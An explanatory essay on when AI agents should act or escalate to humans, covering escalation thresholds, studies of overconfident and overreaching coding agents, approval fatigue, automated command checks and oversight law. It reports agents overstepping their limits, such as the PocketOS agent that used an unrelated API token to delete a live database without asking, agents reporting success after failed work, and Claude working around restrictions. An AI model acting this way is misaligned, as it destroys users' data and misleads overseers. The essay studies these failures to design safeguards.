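*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves the simple version of this rule and tests whether language models follow it. A model should act only if its chance of being right is at least 1 − L/W, where L is the cost of calling for help and W is the cost of a mistake. When a mistake costs four times as much as a call, the threshold is 75%.

Eight models predicted five kinds of decision that people had already made: whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, which of two films a viewer would prefer, and whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable accident. The last task was a side test, because agents rarely face ethical dilemmas.

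In most runs, the model also received a hint about how reliable a simple prediction was in similar cases. For example, the hint might be that the lender had approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. After making its prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or pass the decision to a person.

The researchers estimated each model's threshold, the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. The threshold was 91% for GPT-5 nano but only 53% for the larger GPT-5 mini, which would therefore often act on a prediction barely better than a coin toss. Two other models had thresholds over 100%, so they would usually have escalated even if their predictions were certain to be right. Neither size nor family predicted a model's threshold, so a company that changes models may get far more or far fewer escalations.

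The researchers then removed the hint and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. The models were overconfident in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and type of case. GPT-5 mini's apparent estimate averaged 80%, close to its true accuracy of 78%, but it was as much as 38 percentage points too low on some loans and as much as 27 too high on some Wikipedia comments. This measure is indirect, since a model might escalate for reasons other than a low estimate of its accuracy.

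Telling GPT-5 mini what a mistake would cost and letting it reason at length each helped, and together they raised its share of correct decisions about escalation from 64.7% to 87.1%. Qwen3.5-9B's share rose from 62.0% to 78.8% with both, but hardly improved with either one alone.

Training worked even better. After training on worked examples of the cost calculation, Qwen3.5-9B made almost no mistakes, even on the film task, which the examples didn't cover. But it relied on the hint for its chance of being right. Without the hint, it made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and its share of correct decisions fell to about 84%. When a mistake cost four times as much as a call, only 48% to 68% of its decisions were correct. The training had taught the model to compare costs but not to estimate how likely it was to be wrong, and nobody can give an agent that number during a real outage.

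The leading models of late 2026 may produce more accurate self-assessments than these eight models did, but the most dangerous actions require far more precision than any of these tests measured.

### Why irreversible actions need a fixed rule

A few percentage points of overconfidence matter little for a restart but a lot for the database. If an agent using the simple rule overestimates its accuracy by five points, it will sometimes restart a server when it is only 75% likely to be right. The average loss is then $125, compared with $100 for a call. The same agent will act on the database when its true accuracy is 94.99%, at an average loss of about $50,000, when a call would still have cost $100.

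The mistaken deletion costs 10,000 times as much as a call for help, so to apply the rule, the company would have to tell an agent that is wrong once in 10,000 deletions from one that is wrong once in 1,000. Mistakes that rare are almost impossible to count. The most expensive mistake in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's training examples cost 50 times as much as a call. Even a well-measured error rate may not apply under new conditions.

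The company should therefore require approval for every action that nobody can undo, however confident the agent appears. This costs little, because such actions are rare. If the agent proposes one deletion a week, approvals cost $5,200 a year. That is worthwhile if they prevent one $1 million mistake every 190 years.

Some irreversible actions, such as disconnecting and wiping a server during an attack, can't wait for approval. Engineers can set a measurable trigger for these actions in advance, as they do for a shutdown valve.

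The rule also needs a good list of irreversible actions, some of which look harmless. Restarting a server may erase temporary files that developers need, and nobody can recall an email once a customer has read it.

### Guessing what an instruction means

An agent can also misjudge W, for example by changing the live system instead of a test copy. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents ask when an instruction is vague, and whether they take more care when a mistake would be more serious.

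They built 69 maintenance tasks, such as clearing out old files or restoring an earlier release, each based on a documented incident, security flaw or software feature. They wrote every task in 32 ways, for 2,208 instructions in all. The versions varied in how clearly they described the action, how precisely they identified its target and whether the system was a contained test area or one that other people relied on. The vaguest instructions might refer to "the old one" when several things matched. The agents could act without confirmation, and a program checked what they had changed.

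The tests covered five combinations of model and harness, which acted in 48% to 83% of runs. When they acted, they changed the wrong thing or went further than necessary 55.8% to 67.8% of the time, or in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs.

Vague targets caused most of the problems. When the instruction named the exact target, 67.9% of the agents' actions were safe, compared with only 8.6% when the target was vaguest. When the target was unclear, the agents usually picked something that seemed to fit. A person giving instructions can prevent many of these mistakes by naming the server, file or database.

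The danger made almost no difference to how often agents acted, which was in 65.5% of runs in the contained setting and 64.0% in the shared one. Under the escalation rule, a much larger W should have led them to ask many more questions.

How often an agent asked questions depended on both the model and the harness. DeepSeek-v4 asked a question in 1.7% of runs, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 44.5% in Claude Code. OpenAI's Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's harness but only 10.5% in another. Ji and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's harness gives the model a tool for asking the user. If so, a company could get the same model to ask more often by adding such a tool.

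These rates don't show how often agents overstep in ordinary work, because the researchers deliberately made most instructions vague and tested mainly small, cheap models. The comparison between safe and dangerous settings is more useful, because the tasks were otherwise the same.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for bookings, payments and vehicle records. On Friday 24 April 2026, an agent assigned a different task destroyed the company's live database. The founder, Jer Crane, described what happened the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

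The agent was the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a practice copy of the live system, when a login credential didn't match and the task stalled. The agent could have reported the mismatch and stopped, but it set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems.

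To do that, it needed an API token, a kind of password for programs. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web addresses and didn't know that the token also allowed deletions. The agent sent a single command. Railway's system didn't require confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds.

The volume contained the live database. According to Crane, Railway kept the volume's backups on the volume itself, so they disappeared too, and the newest copy he could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, drivers arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

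Getting help from people was slow as well. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later the company still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. Railway told Chandler that much of the delay arose because a support engineer thought someone was already handling the case (*AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, 2026).

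On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that the recovery was apparently complete. Railway restored the data from a separate set of disaster backups, which took about an hour according to SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026).

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and had not checked. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but this one fits the facts. It also shows a weakness of the escalation rule. If an agent mistakes a volume for a staging copy, its estimate of W will be tiny, and under the rule it should go ahead. A requirement to get approval before deleting any volume doesn't depend on that guess.

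The agent did have a written rule about destructive actions. The version it quoted banned destructive commands in git, a program that tracks changes to code, unless the user asked for them. Read literally, the rule didn't cover a storage volume, although an engineer would have understood its purpose. Either way, a rule in the instructions could influence the model but could not block the command.

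### Limits that don't depend on the agent's judgement

The most direct protection would have been a token that couldn't delete the database. Crane complained that every Railway token gave full access. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but admits that the right choice wasn't obvious when creating one. Some of these tokens work only in one project or environment, so a token for staging could not have deleted the live database. But Crane's token was for managing web addresses, and if he had needed it for the live system, a token limited to that system might still have been able to delete the database. Crane therefore wants tokens that also limit the type of operation.

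Railway already had a second protection, but it didn't cover the command the agent used. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their minds, while a deletion by a program took effect at once. A Railway employee had already explained this difference in a support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), after another customer lost a volume on 13 April. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to deletions by programs.

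If a delay like this lets the shop undo a deletion at a cost of $500, W falls from $1 million to $500, and the threshold for calling a person rises from 0.01% to 20%. The shop could then let the agent delete some volumes by itself. But somebody has to notice a mistake within 48 hours, and the agent must not be able to shorten the delay.

The delay also protects only against the deletion of a whole volume, and an agent can erase the data inside a volume without deleting it. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had done this by accident asked Railway for the same kind of recovery as PocketOS. Railway answered that the situations were very different because its safeguards were for the loss of a whole volume.

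Separate backups protect against more kinds of mistake, including unforeseen ones, as long as the agent can't reach them. They saved PocketOS's data, although its customers' Saturday was still disrupted. Chandler describes a similar case in March, in which Claude Code deleted the live database of an online course provider, DataTalks.Club. Amazon restored the data within 24 hours. Afterwards, the founder, Alexey Grigorev, added backups in more places, tested every day that he could restore them, and turned on protection against deletion, but made no changes to the agent.

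The daily test matters because a backup, like a shutdown valve, can fail without anyone noticing until they need it. An agent reportedly wiped a finished season of a television show weeks before its release, destroying months of work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. In September, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'I broke something'* that a Claude Code agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

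Crane also wants systems to require a confirmation that an agent can't give by itself, such as a reply to a text message. The hosting company's software would then enforce the fixed rule for irreversible actions, even if the agent misunderstood its instructions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases in which Claude worked around a restriction, though the real-world effects were minimal.

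The drawback of tightly limiting an agent's permissions is that it has to call for help more often. At PocketOS, calling for help was the right response to the missing credential. A simple rule could require the agent to call whenever a task needs access that nobody has given it for that task.

### Agents that investigate while engineers decide

Many companies avoid the problem by letting agents view all their systems but make very few changes. In a survey reported in *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* (Pogorelec, 2026), 77% of respondents said their organisation hesitated to let AI make operational decisions without approval.

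Amazon's team for Kiro, a programming assistant, has an agent investigate incidents but leaves the response to an engineer. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an alarm at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, when answers from one of the service's language models were stopping halfway. A program started an agent, which chose from an index of 107 written playbooks, searched the logs and tested several explanations. After 13 minutes and 35 seconds, the agent posted a diagnosis and a recommendation, with links to its evidence. The engineer on call only had to read this and decide what to do.

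When the evidence is ambiguous, the agent sends the same question to models from three companies and gathers more evidence if their answers differ. This is a practical substitute for prompting one model to rate its confidence, though all three models could make the same mistake.

Somarouthu reports that 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read information. That figure alone is little reassurance, since a single call deleted the PocketOS database. The agent's read-only access to Amazon's cloud accounts is better protection, because it prevents the agent from deleting a database there. The report also comes from the vendor that sells the agent, and one incident chosen by the vendor can't show how often the agent's diagnoses are right.

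A team at Anthropic uses Claude in much the same way for failures in the systems that test and release its software. According to Anthropic's *Claude on call*, also a vendor's account, the agent posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. Engineers review most of its proposed fixes before they take effect. The decision to wake an engineer combines fixed rules with the agent's judgement. For example, a rule might call an engineer if more than 2% of requests fail for over five minutes outside a planned release. Such a rule works even if the agent has mistakenly concluded that nothing is wrong.

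Conference slides published by USENIX (2025) recommend a similar division, in which an agent starts with read-only access and any change needs a preview, a stated reason, a link to the incident record and a person's confirmation.

The drawback is that the engineer still has to wake up. If a restart would fix the problem and cost $500 at worst, the escalation rule suggests that the agent should often restart without asking for approval.

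### Should an agent respond first?

In *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, Boris Tane (2026) argues that agents should respond first to every alert. He says companies designed on-call work around a shortage of human attention. They set alerts to go off late because each one might wake somebody, and they ignore small warning signs, such as a queue slightly longer than usual. An agent can investigate thousands of these signs. It would close the false alarms, fix what it could, and call an engineer only for a new kind of problem, with the evidence ready. Tane is building a product for this, so he has a commercial interest in the idea.

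In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Lorin Hochstein (2026) expects agents to handle many incidents successfully. He worries that in a complex incident it can't handle, an agent will try a repair instead of calling somebody, make things worse, and perhaps try another. The engineer who arrives later must understand both the original failure and everything the agent has done, and the agent may keep making changes while she works. Hochstein also expects more capable models to be harder to predict, because they may pursue a goal in ways no colleague would.

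Both are partly right about how agents behave today. In SREGym's tests, Stratus often repaired a fault despite a wrong diagnosis, because it undid failed changes and tried again. That supports Tane, at least for mistakes that an agent can reverse. But his plan also requires the agent to recognise when it needs help. In Incident-Arena, agents that had made only part of a repair usually reported that they had finished, so they would not have called an engineer.

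The escalation rule can help decide whether the agent should try a repair first or call the engineer at the start. Suppose a failed repair adds an hour to an outage that costs $20 a minute, for a total of $1,200. If the agent makes things worse in 2% of alerts, letting it try first costs an average of $24, which is less than the $100 for calling the engineer at the start. If it makes things worse in 30% of alerts, the average is $360, and the agent should call her immediately. The break-even point is about 8%. If a failed repair cost a million dollars, the break-even point would be 0.01%.

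This favours Tane's approach for common faults whose fixes can be undone, especially when waiting would do a lot of harm. It favours Hochstein's caution when alerts match no known pattern, or when a change could spread through systems that many services share. In Ji and colleagues' experiment, agents changed more than they should have in 59.8% of runs involving deployments and live traffic and in 77.2% of those involving infrastructure and monitoring. The highest rate for any other kind of task was 37.6%.

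A company could also reduce the danger Hochstein describes without giving up the agent's speed. It could allow two attempts at a repair before a timer calls the engineer, make the agent undo each failed attempt, and block all further changes by the agent once she takes over. For a serious alert, it could call her when the agent starts work. The call costs $100 but doesn't delay the repair, and she would arrive before the agent had made many changes.

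Tane suggests starting with the noisiest alert, giving an agent read-only access and comparing its conclusions with the engineers' for two weeks. This is an easy and sensible way to test how well the agent investigates, but it can't settle his disagreement with Hochstein, because an agent with read-only access can't make anything worse, and a frequent alert is unlikely to involve a new kind of failure. A better test would be to let agents make changes in a copy of the system, give them failures that no runbook covers, and count how many changes they make before they call anyone.

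## What a human supervisor adds and when supervision fails

Calling an engineer helps only if she makes a better decision than the agent would have made alone. To do that, she has to notice the problem, understand it, have the time and power to act, and have information the agent lacks.

Each of these can fail separately. Suppose the online shop's agent is about to delete a storage volume that it has mistaken for a test copy. The engineer may miss the proposal among forty others, or read it without realising that the volume holds the order database. She may realise too late; the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds. She may realise in time but be unable to stop the agent because it has its own login to the hosting company. Or she may have a stop button and plenty of time but have no more information about the volume than the agent has, and approve the deletion.

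Her chance of catching an error, q, is therefore the product of the probabilities of five conditions, each calculated given that the earlier ones hold. If each probability is 90%, q is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If she has no time to act, q is zero, even if she is well trained.

A supervisor can notice a problem without understanding its cause. In *Characteristics of Dynamic Positioning Operators' Situation Awareness and Decision Making* (2021), Øvergård, Sorensen and colleagues interviewed 13 operators of systems that hold a ship in position automatically. The operators described 24 incidents in which they had prevented an accident. They recognised that something was wrong in 19 of them but identified the cause in time in only 10. Partial understanding was often enough, perhaps because stopping the ship's drift and clearing its gangway protect people whatever the cause. The study can't show how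 often supervision works, because it included only successful recoveries.

The nuclear crews and pilots who recovered from situations their procedures didn't cover also knew things the procedures left out. They were operating the plant or aircraft themselves when the trouble began, whereas the supervisor of an automated system may not have touched the controls for months.

### Bainbridge's ironies

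Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers who consider operators unreliable automate as much as they can and leave the rest to people. The remaining tasks tend to be the hardest, and operators can no longer prepare for them by doing the easy ones, because the machine now does those.

Physical skill fades first. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with few adjustments, but after a long period of watching a machine, she may overshoot and have to correct repeatedly, as a beginner does. She also takes over only when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

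Knowledge fades too, because people recall most easily what they use often. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have that experience. Even an expert needs to know the plant's current state. Operators who controlled a plant manually would arrive 15 to 30 minutes early for their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. An engineer woken by her phone at three in the morning doesn't get this preparation, even if she wrote the runbook.

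Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't watch effectively for a rare event for more than about half an hour. An alarm can detect the event instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Automation can also conceal a fault by compensating for it. If a cooling pipe slowly clogs, for example, the controller may keep opening the valve a little further, so the temperature looks normal until the valve is fully open.

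If a company uses a computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, even an alert supervisor can't check its decisions as it makes them. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The supervisor can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

Bainbridge's remedies depend on the process. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine should do it automatically. If a failure can become dangerous within seconds, the response must be automatic and reliable. If such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, the process should not be built. In other cases, operators could run the plant by hand for part of each shift or practise on a simulator. Simulators cannot reproduce unknown faults, so the training should teach general strategies. Bainbridge found it odd that companies trained operators to follow instructions and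 then relied on them to supply the intelligence missing from those instructions. She also concluded that the most successful automation may need the most spending on training, because its operators get the least practice.

Automation can make a system safer overall even if its operators get worse at handling emergencies. Suppose it reduces a plant's emergencies from ten a year to one, but the operators get less practice and become twice as likely to mishandle an emergency, going from 10% to 20%. The plant then has one mishandled emergency every five years instead of one every year. However, a company that assumes its operators are as good as before would expect only one every ten years.

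### Complacency and recovery in experiments

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested how well people notice automation's mistakes. Forty people flew a simple PC flight simulator in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored for malfunctions and missed some. For some people the system's detection rate stayed constant, and for others it switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the people with the constant system were substantially worse than the others at noticing what it had missed.

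When people only had to monitor, they detected malfunctions very well, whether or not the system's reliability varied. Complacency in this experiment therefore depended mainly on where people directed their attention. Attending to the fuel instead can be a sensible choice, since it needed managing and the system usually seemed to be working.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), also found that complacency arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't remove it. An engineer who approves an agent's requests while writing her own code is in much the same position as the people who had fuel to manage.

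The amount of automation also matters. In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that had each compared at least two degrees of automation. A system had a higher degree if it did more of the work at a given stage or also took over later stages. The stages were collecting information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For each experiment, the researchers calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if performance always improved with more automation and −1 if it always got worse.

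More automation tended to go with better routine performance (an average correlation of 0.51) but worse performance after the automation broke down and people had to take over (−0.34). It also tended to leave people less aware of what was going on (−0.29).

The trade-off between routine performance and recovery was sharpest in the six experiments that compared systems that only analysed information with systems that also chose the action. The correlation for routine performance rose to 0.68, and the correlation for recovery fell to −0.90. These results favour leaving the decision to an engineer, as Amazon's Kiro team does.

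However, only two of those six experiments measured recovery, so the −0.90 is much weaker evidence than it looks. Most of the 18 experiments used students. Few of the original papers reported how large each difference was, so the researchers had to work from whether it was statistically significant. In a reply to another automation researcher, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such data can predict how people will perform in any reasonably complex system. The results are good evidence of a trade-off in simple laboratory tasks, but a company can't use them to calculate how much slower its engineers will become.

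### Approval fatigue

Coding agents provide much larger samples because they record every approval. Anthropic's Claude Code originally asked users for approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests and that many stopped paying close attention over time, a problem known as approval fatigue. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August 2026.

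A high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless, because most of the requests were probably harmless. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude showed them before starting work. Though some were presumably matters of taste, these rejections show that people do object when asked about a whole piece of work instead of a single command.

Users also change how they supervise as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to watching and stepping in. The most common reason for interrupting, in 32% of cases, was to give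 Claude a correction or technical information it lacked.

That interpretation is plausible, but the counts don't show whether people interrupted the actions that mattered. Users who stay for 750 sessions may also have been different from the start. Supervision was also less common on harder work. Among customers who build their own agents on Claude, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Claude itself made these classifications.

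To measure q directly, Anthropic hired a research company to plant errors. 1,053 paid professional testers used Claude Code in a test environment, knowing that someone was evaluating them but not what for. Once in each session, the text of a permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

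An automatic check, which uses a language model to review each command, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. These included 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers blocked six that the check had missed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, just over half a percentage point more than the check alone.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automatic check the default, and the experiment favours the check in two ways. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they were probably less careful than an engineer whose company's database is at risk. The planted commands were also obviously dangerous, so recognising them took no special knowledge of the system. The true q for a good engineer may be well above 13.6%. The decline from 17% to 5% is harder to explain by low stakes,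 because the testers had as little at stake early in a session as later.

The automatic check did less well when the danger depended on what the user had meant. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" some proposed changes as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. The user knows what she meant, so she has an advantage over the check if she carefully reads what she is asked to approve. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

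The check doesn't get tired, and its designers also hide the agent's explanations from it so that they can't influence its decision. Human reviewers usually see those explanations, and in HANDBOOK.md's office tasks, agents that had failed nearly always reported success.

### Reviewing 50 proposals instead of 1,000

Suppose the shop's agent makes 1,000 proposals, of which 10 are harmful. An attentive engineer catches 80% of the harmful ones, so two go ahead. After hundreds of routine approvals, she catches only 20%, so eight go ahead and the harm quadruples, even though the agent is no worse than before.

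The shop could instead send her only the 50 proposals that look riskiest, such as those that delete data or change something outside the agent's task, and let the other 950 go ahead. At a minute each, she would finish in 50 minutes instead of almost 17 hours. If all 10 harmful proposals are among the 50, one in five of those she reads is harmful instead of one in a hundred, which gives her a much better reason to keep looking. How well this works depends on how many of the harmful proposals the selection finds.

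| Proposals reviewed | Harmful ones among them | Share she catches | Harmful actions carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000, attentive throughout | 10 | 80% | 2 |
| All 1,000, tired | 10 | 20% | 8 |
| 50 selected | 10 | 80% | 2 |
| 50 selected | 5 | 80% | 6 |
| 50 selected | 2 | 80% | 8.4 |

The selection only has to include three of the 10 harmful proposals to beat a tired engineer who reads everything. In a novel condition it may include fewer, because a harmful proposal can look routine to whoever wrote the selection rules. Separate backups and limits on the agent's permissions still help in that case.

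The calculation also assumes that the reviewer is good at catching harmful proposals when she is fresh. If she caught only 17% of them even then, as the testers did early in their sessions, at least 8.3 of the 10 would go ahead even with perfect selection. The shop would do better to give her more information about each proposal or put someone else in charge.

An organization can test whether its human supervisor catches harmful proposals by occasionally planting one that can't run. It should plant only a few. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the computer.

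### One pilot awake and one asleep

Airlines have relied for decades on a second pilot to catch the first one's mistakes. Aircraft manufacturers have now proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise phase of long flights, for two to two and a half hours at a time, while the other sleeps but remains on call.

*Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) assessed flying with one pilot at the controls for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). The project combined interviews, a survey, earlier research and two experiments in realistic simulators. It compared this way of flying with normal two-pilot flying in situations such as a fire, bad weather ahead or an unexpected change of speed.

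The second pilot mainly checked the first pilot's decisions and shared the work. Normally one pilot can fly while the other talks to air traffic control, but a lone pilot has to do both. For several of the situations, the researchers concluded that flying with one pilot would be as safe as flying with two only if an aircraft system or a new procedure did the cross-checking. In one simulated medical emergency in the cabin, a lone pilot made a mistake in choosing an airport to divert to, and the crew corrected it only after the second pilot returned to the cockpit.

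Pilots who expected the medical emergency to get worse and called their colleague early had less to cope with than those who waited. This supports calling a person when an agent starts work on a serious problem, rather than after its attempts have failed.

A sleeping pilot can't help immediately. Earlier research suggests that grogginess after waking can last up to 35 minutes, and the pilot also needs a briefing before taking over. In the fires the Swissair investigators studied, crews had only 17 minutes on average. The European researchers assume that in a fire the second pilot would have to start helping while still groggy.

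In the simulator, pilots who had just woken showed no measurable loss of performance, and crews dealt with an engine fire equally well whether or not one pilot had been resting. But few pilots took part, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. Crews also said they found it hard to work as a team again after a sudden return to two-pilot flying.

The project concluded that equivalent safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpits, according to AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025). EASA wants more research and new technology before it recommends going further. The project's conclusion is a judgement about the evidence and doesn't prove that flying with one pilot at the controls is more dangerous. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems meant to replace the second pilot, so they could not test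 how well those systems would work.

IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, goes further and argues that automation can't make up for a missing pilot without reducing safety. Its members have an obvious interest in the answer, but the study supports them, at least for today's aircraft.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes human supervision a legal duty for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These include systems that help keep electricity, water and gas supplies or critical digital infrastructure safe, but probably not the online shop's agent.

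Developers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, these people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for signs that it is going wrong, interpret its output correctly, and ignore or reverse that output. They must also be able to stop the system safely, for example with a stop button. Under another article, an organisation that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

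These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them shortly beforehand, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

Article 14 covers noticing, understanding and the power to act, but it doesn't specify how much time a supervisor must have or what share of errors she must catch. It does require that she be able to remain aware of people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Awareness may not be enough, because *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found that neither training nor instructions can prevent this bias. A well-trained engineer with a warning about over-reliance and a working stop button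 might still approve nearly everything. Planting a few harmful proposals among those she reviews would reveal the problem, but Article 14 doesn't require companies to do so.

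## How much successful operation justifies removing the supervisor

If an engineer catches almost none of the harmful proposals planted to test her, the online shop may stop paying her to supervise the agent. It will probably argue mainly that the agent has handled hundreds of incidents without a mistake. The strength of that argument depends on how many incidents there were, how the shop counted them and what has changed since.

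### The rule of three

Suppose the agent fails in a share p of incidents, and each incident is independent of the others. The chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

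p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) recommended it to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations.

After 300 successes and no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 1%. An agent that failed 1% of the time would have slightly less than a 5% chance of such a record. A limit of one in 10,000 requires about 30,000 successes with no failures. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of incidents, so a 1% limit would then require about 470 incidents.

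Under the simple escalation rule, if a call to the engineer costs $100, the length of the clean record the agent needs depends on how much a mistake costs.

| Action | Cost of a mistake | Highest acceptable error rate | Successes needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart a server | $500 | 20% | About 15 | Under two weeks, at ten a week |
| Restore an earlier release | $5,000 | 2% | About 150 | A year, at three a week |
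| Delete a database | $1 million | 0.01% | About 30,000 | Almost 580 years, at one a week |

### Why testing can't show very low failure rates

In 1993, two papers argued that no practical amount of testing could show that software was reliable enough for the most dangerous jobs. One of them, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), considers a program that has run for t hours without failing. For an observer who knows nothing else about the program, the probability that it will run for another s hours without failing is t/(t + s). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore 50%.

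Airliners must have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met this requirement would still have roughly a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years. For an airliner's software to have even odds of running a billion hours without a catastrophic failure, it would first have to run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without one.

Littlewood and Strigini's approach also gives a less pessimistic estimate than the rule of three. After n successes and no failures, the chance that the next attempt fails is 1/(n + 2), or 0.33% after 300 successes. But the shop would still need about 10,000 deletions without a failure to bring that chance down to 0.01%, which would take 192 years.

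*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long it would take to observe a rare failure in testing. If a flight-control system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, a single test unit would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 units running at once, the average wait for the first failure would be 114 years.

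Correcting faults as they appear doesn't sufficiently shorten the wait before removing the supervisor, because the frequent faults show up first. In a military-style command and control system described by Littlewood and Strigini, the total running time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

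Another idea is to have several teams write the same program and let the versions vote. This relies on the versions failing independently, so that they are almost never wrong together. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which 27 separately written versions received a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Even a long test might miss this weakness. If versions failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably show no joint failure.

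Regulators have found ways to avoid the problem. British nuclear guidance in the early 1990s did not allow safety software to be credited with a failure rate below one in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed greater reliability also had to have separate protection. Regulators certified airliner software based on good development practice instead of a measured failure rate.

Testing is still useful for the shop, which can accept a much higher failure rate than one in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli also found an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but can process test inputs quickly. A system that receives one input a month, tested at a tenth of a second per input, would need only 16 days of testing. An agent that handles ten incidents a week might also be tested faster than real incidents arrive. An average run in Incident-Arena cost $1.46 to $3.38, so 30,000 simulated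 incidents would cost between $44,000 and $101,000 at those rates. If the agent passed them all, the shop could claim a failure rate of at most one in 10,000, but only for incidents like the simulated ones, and only if its checks could recognise every failure.

### What the count assumes

The rule of three applies only if the counted incidents resemble those the agent will face. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. Similarly, if the shop tests its agent in a quiet spring, the results are weak evidence of how it will perform during the December sale. The engineer can also unintentionally bias the record by taking over whenever an incident looks difficult, since the agent's 300 successes then come only from incidents that looked easy.

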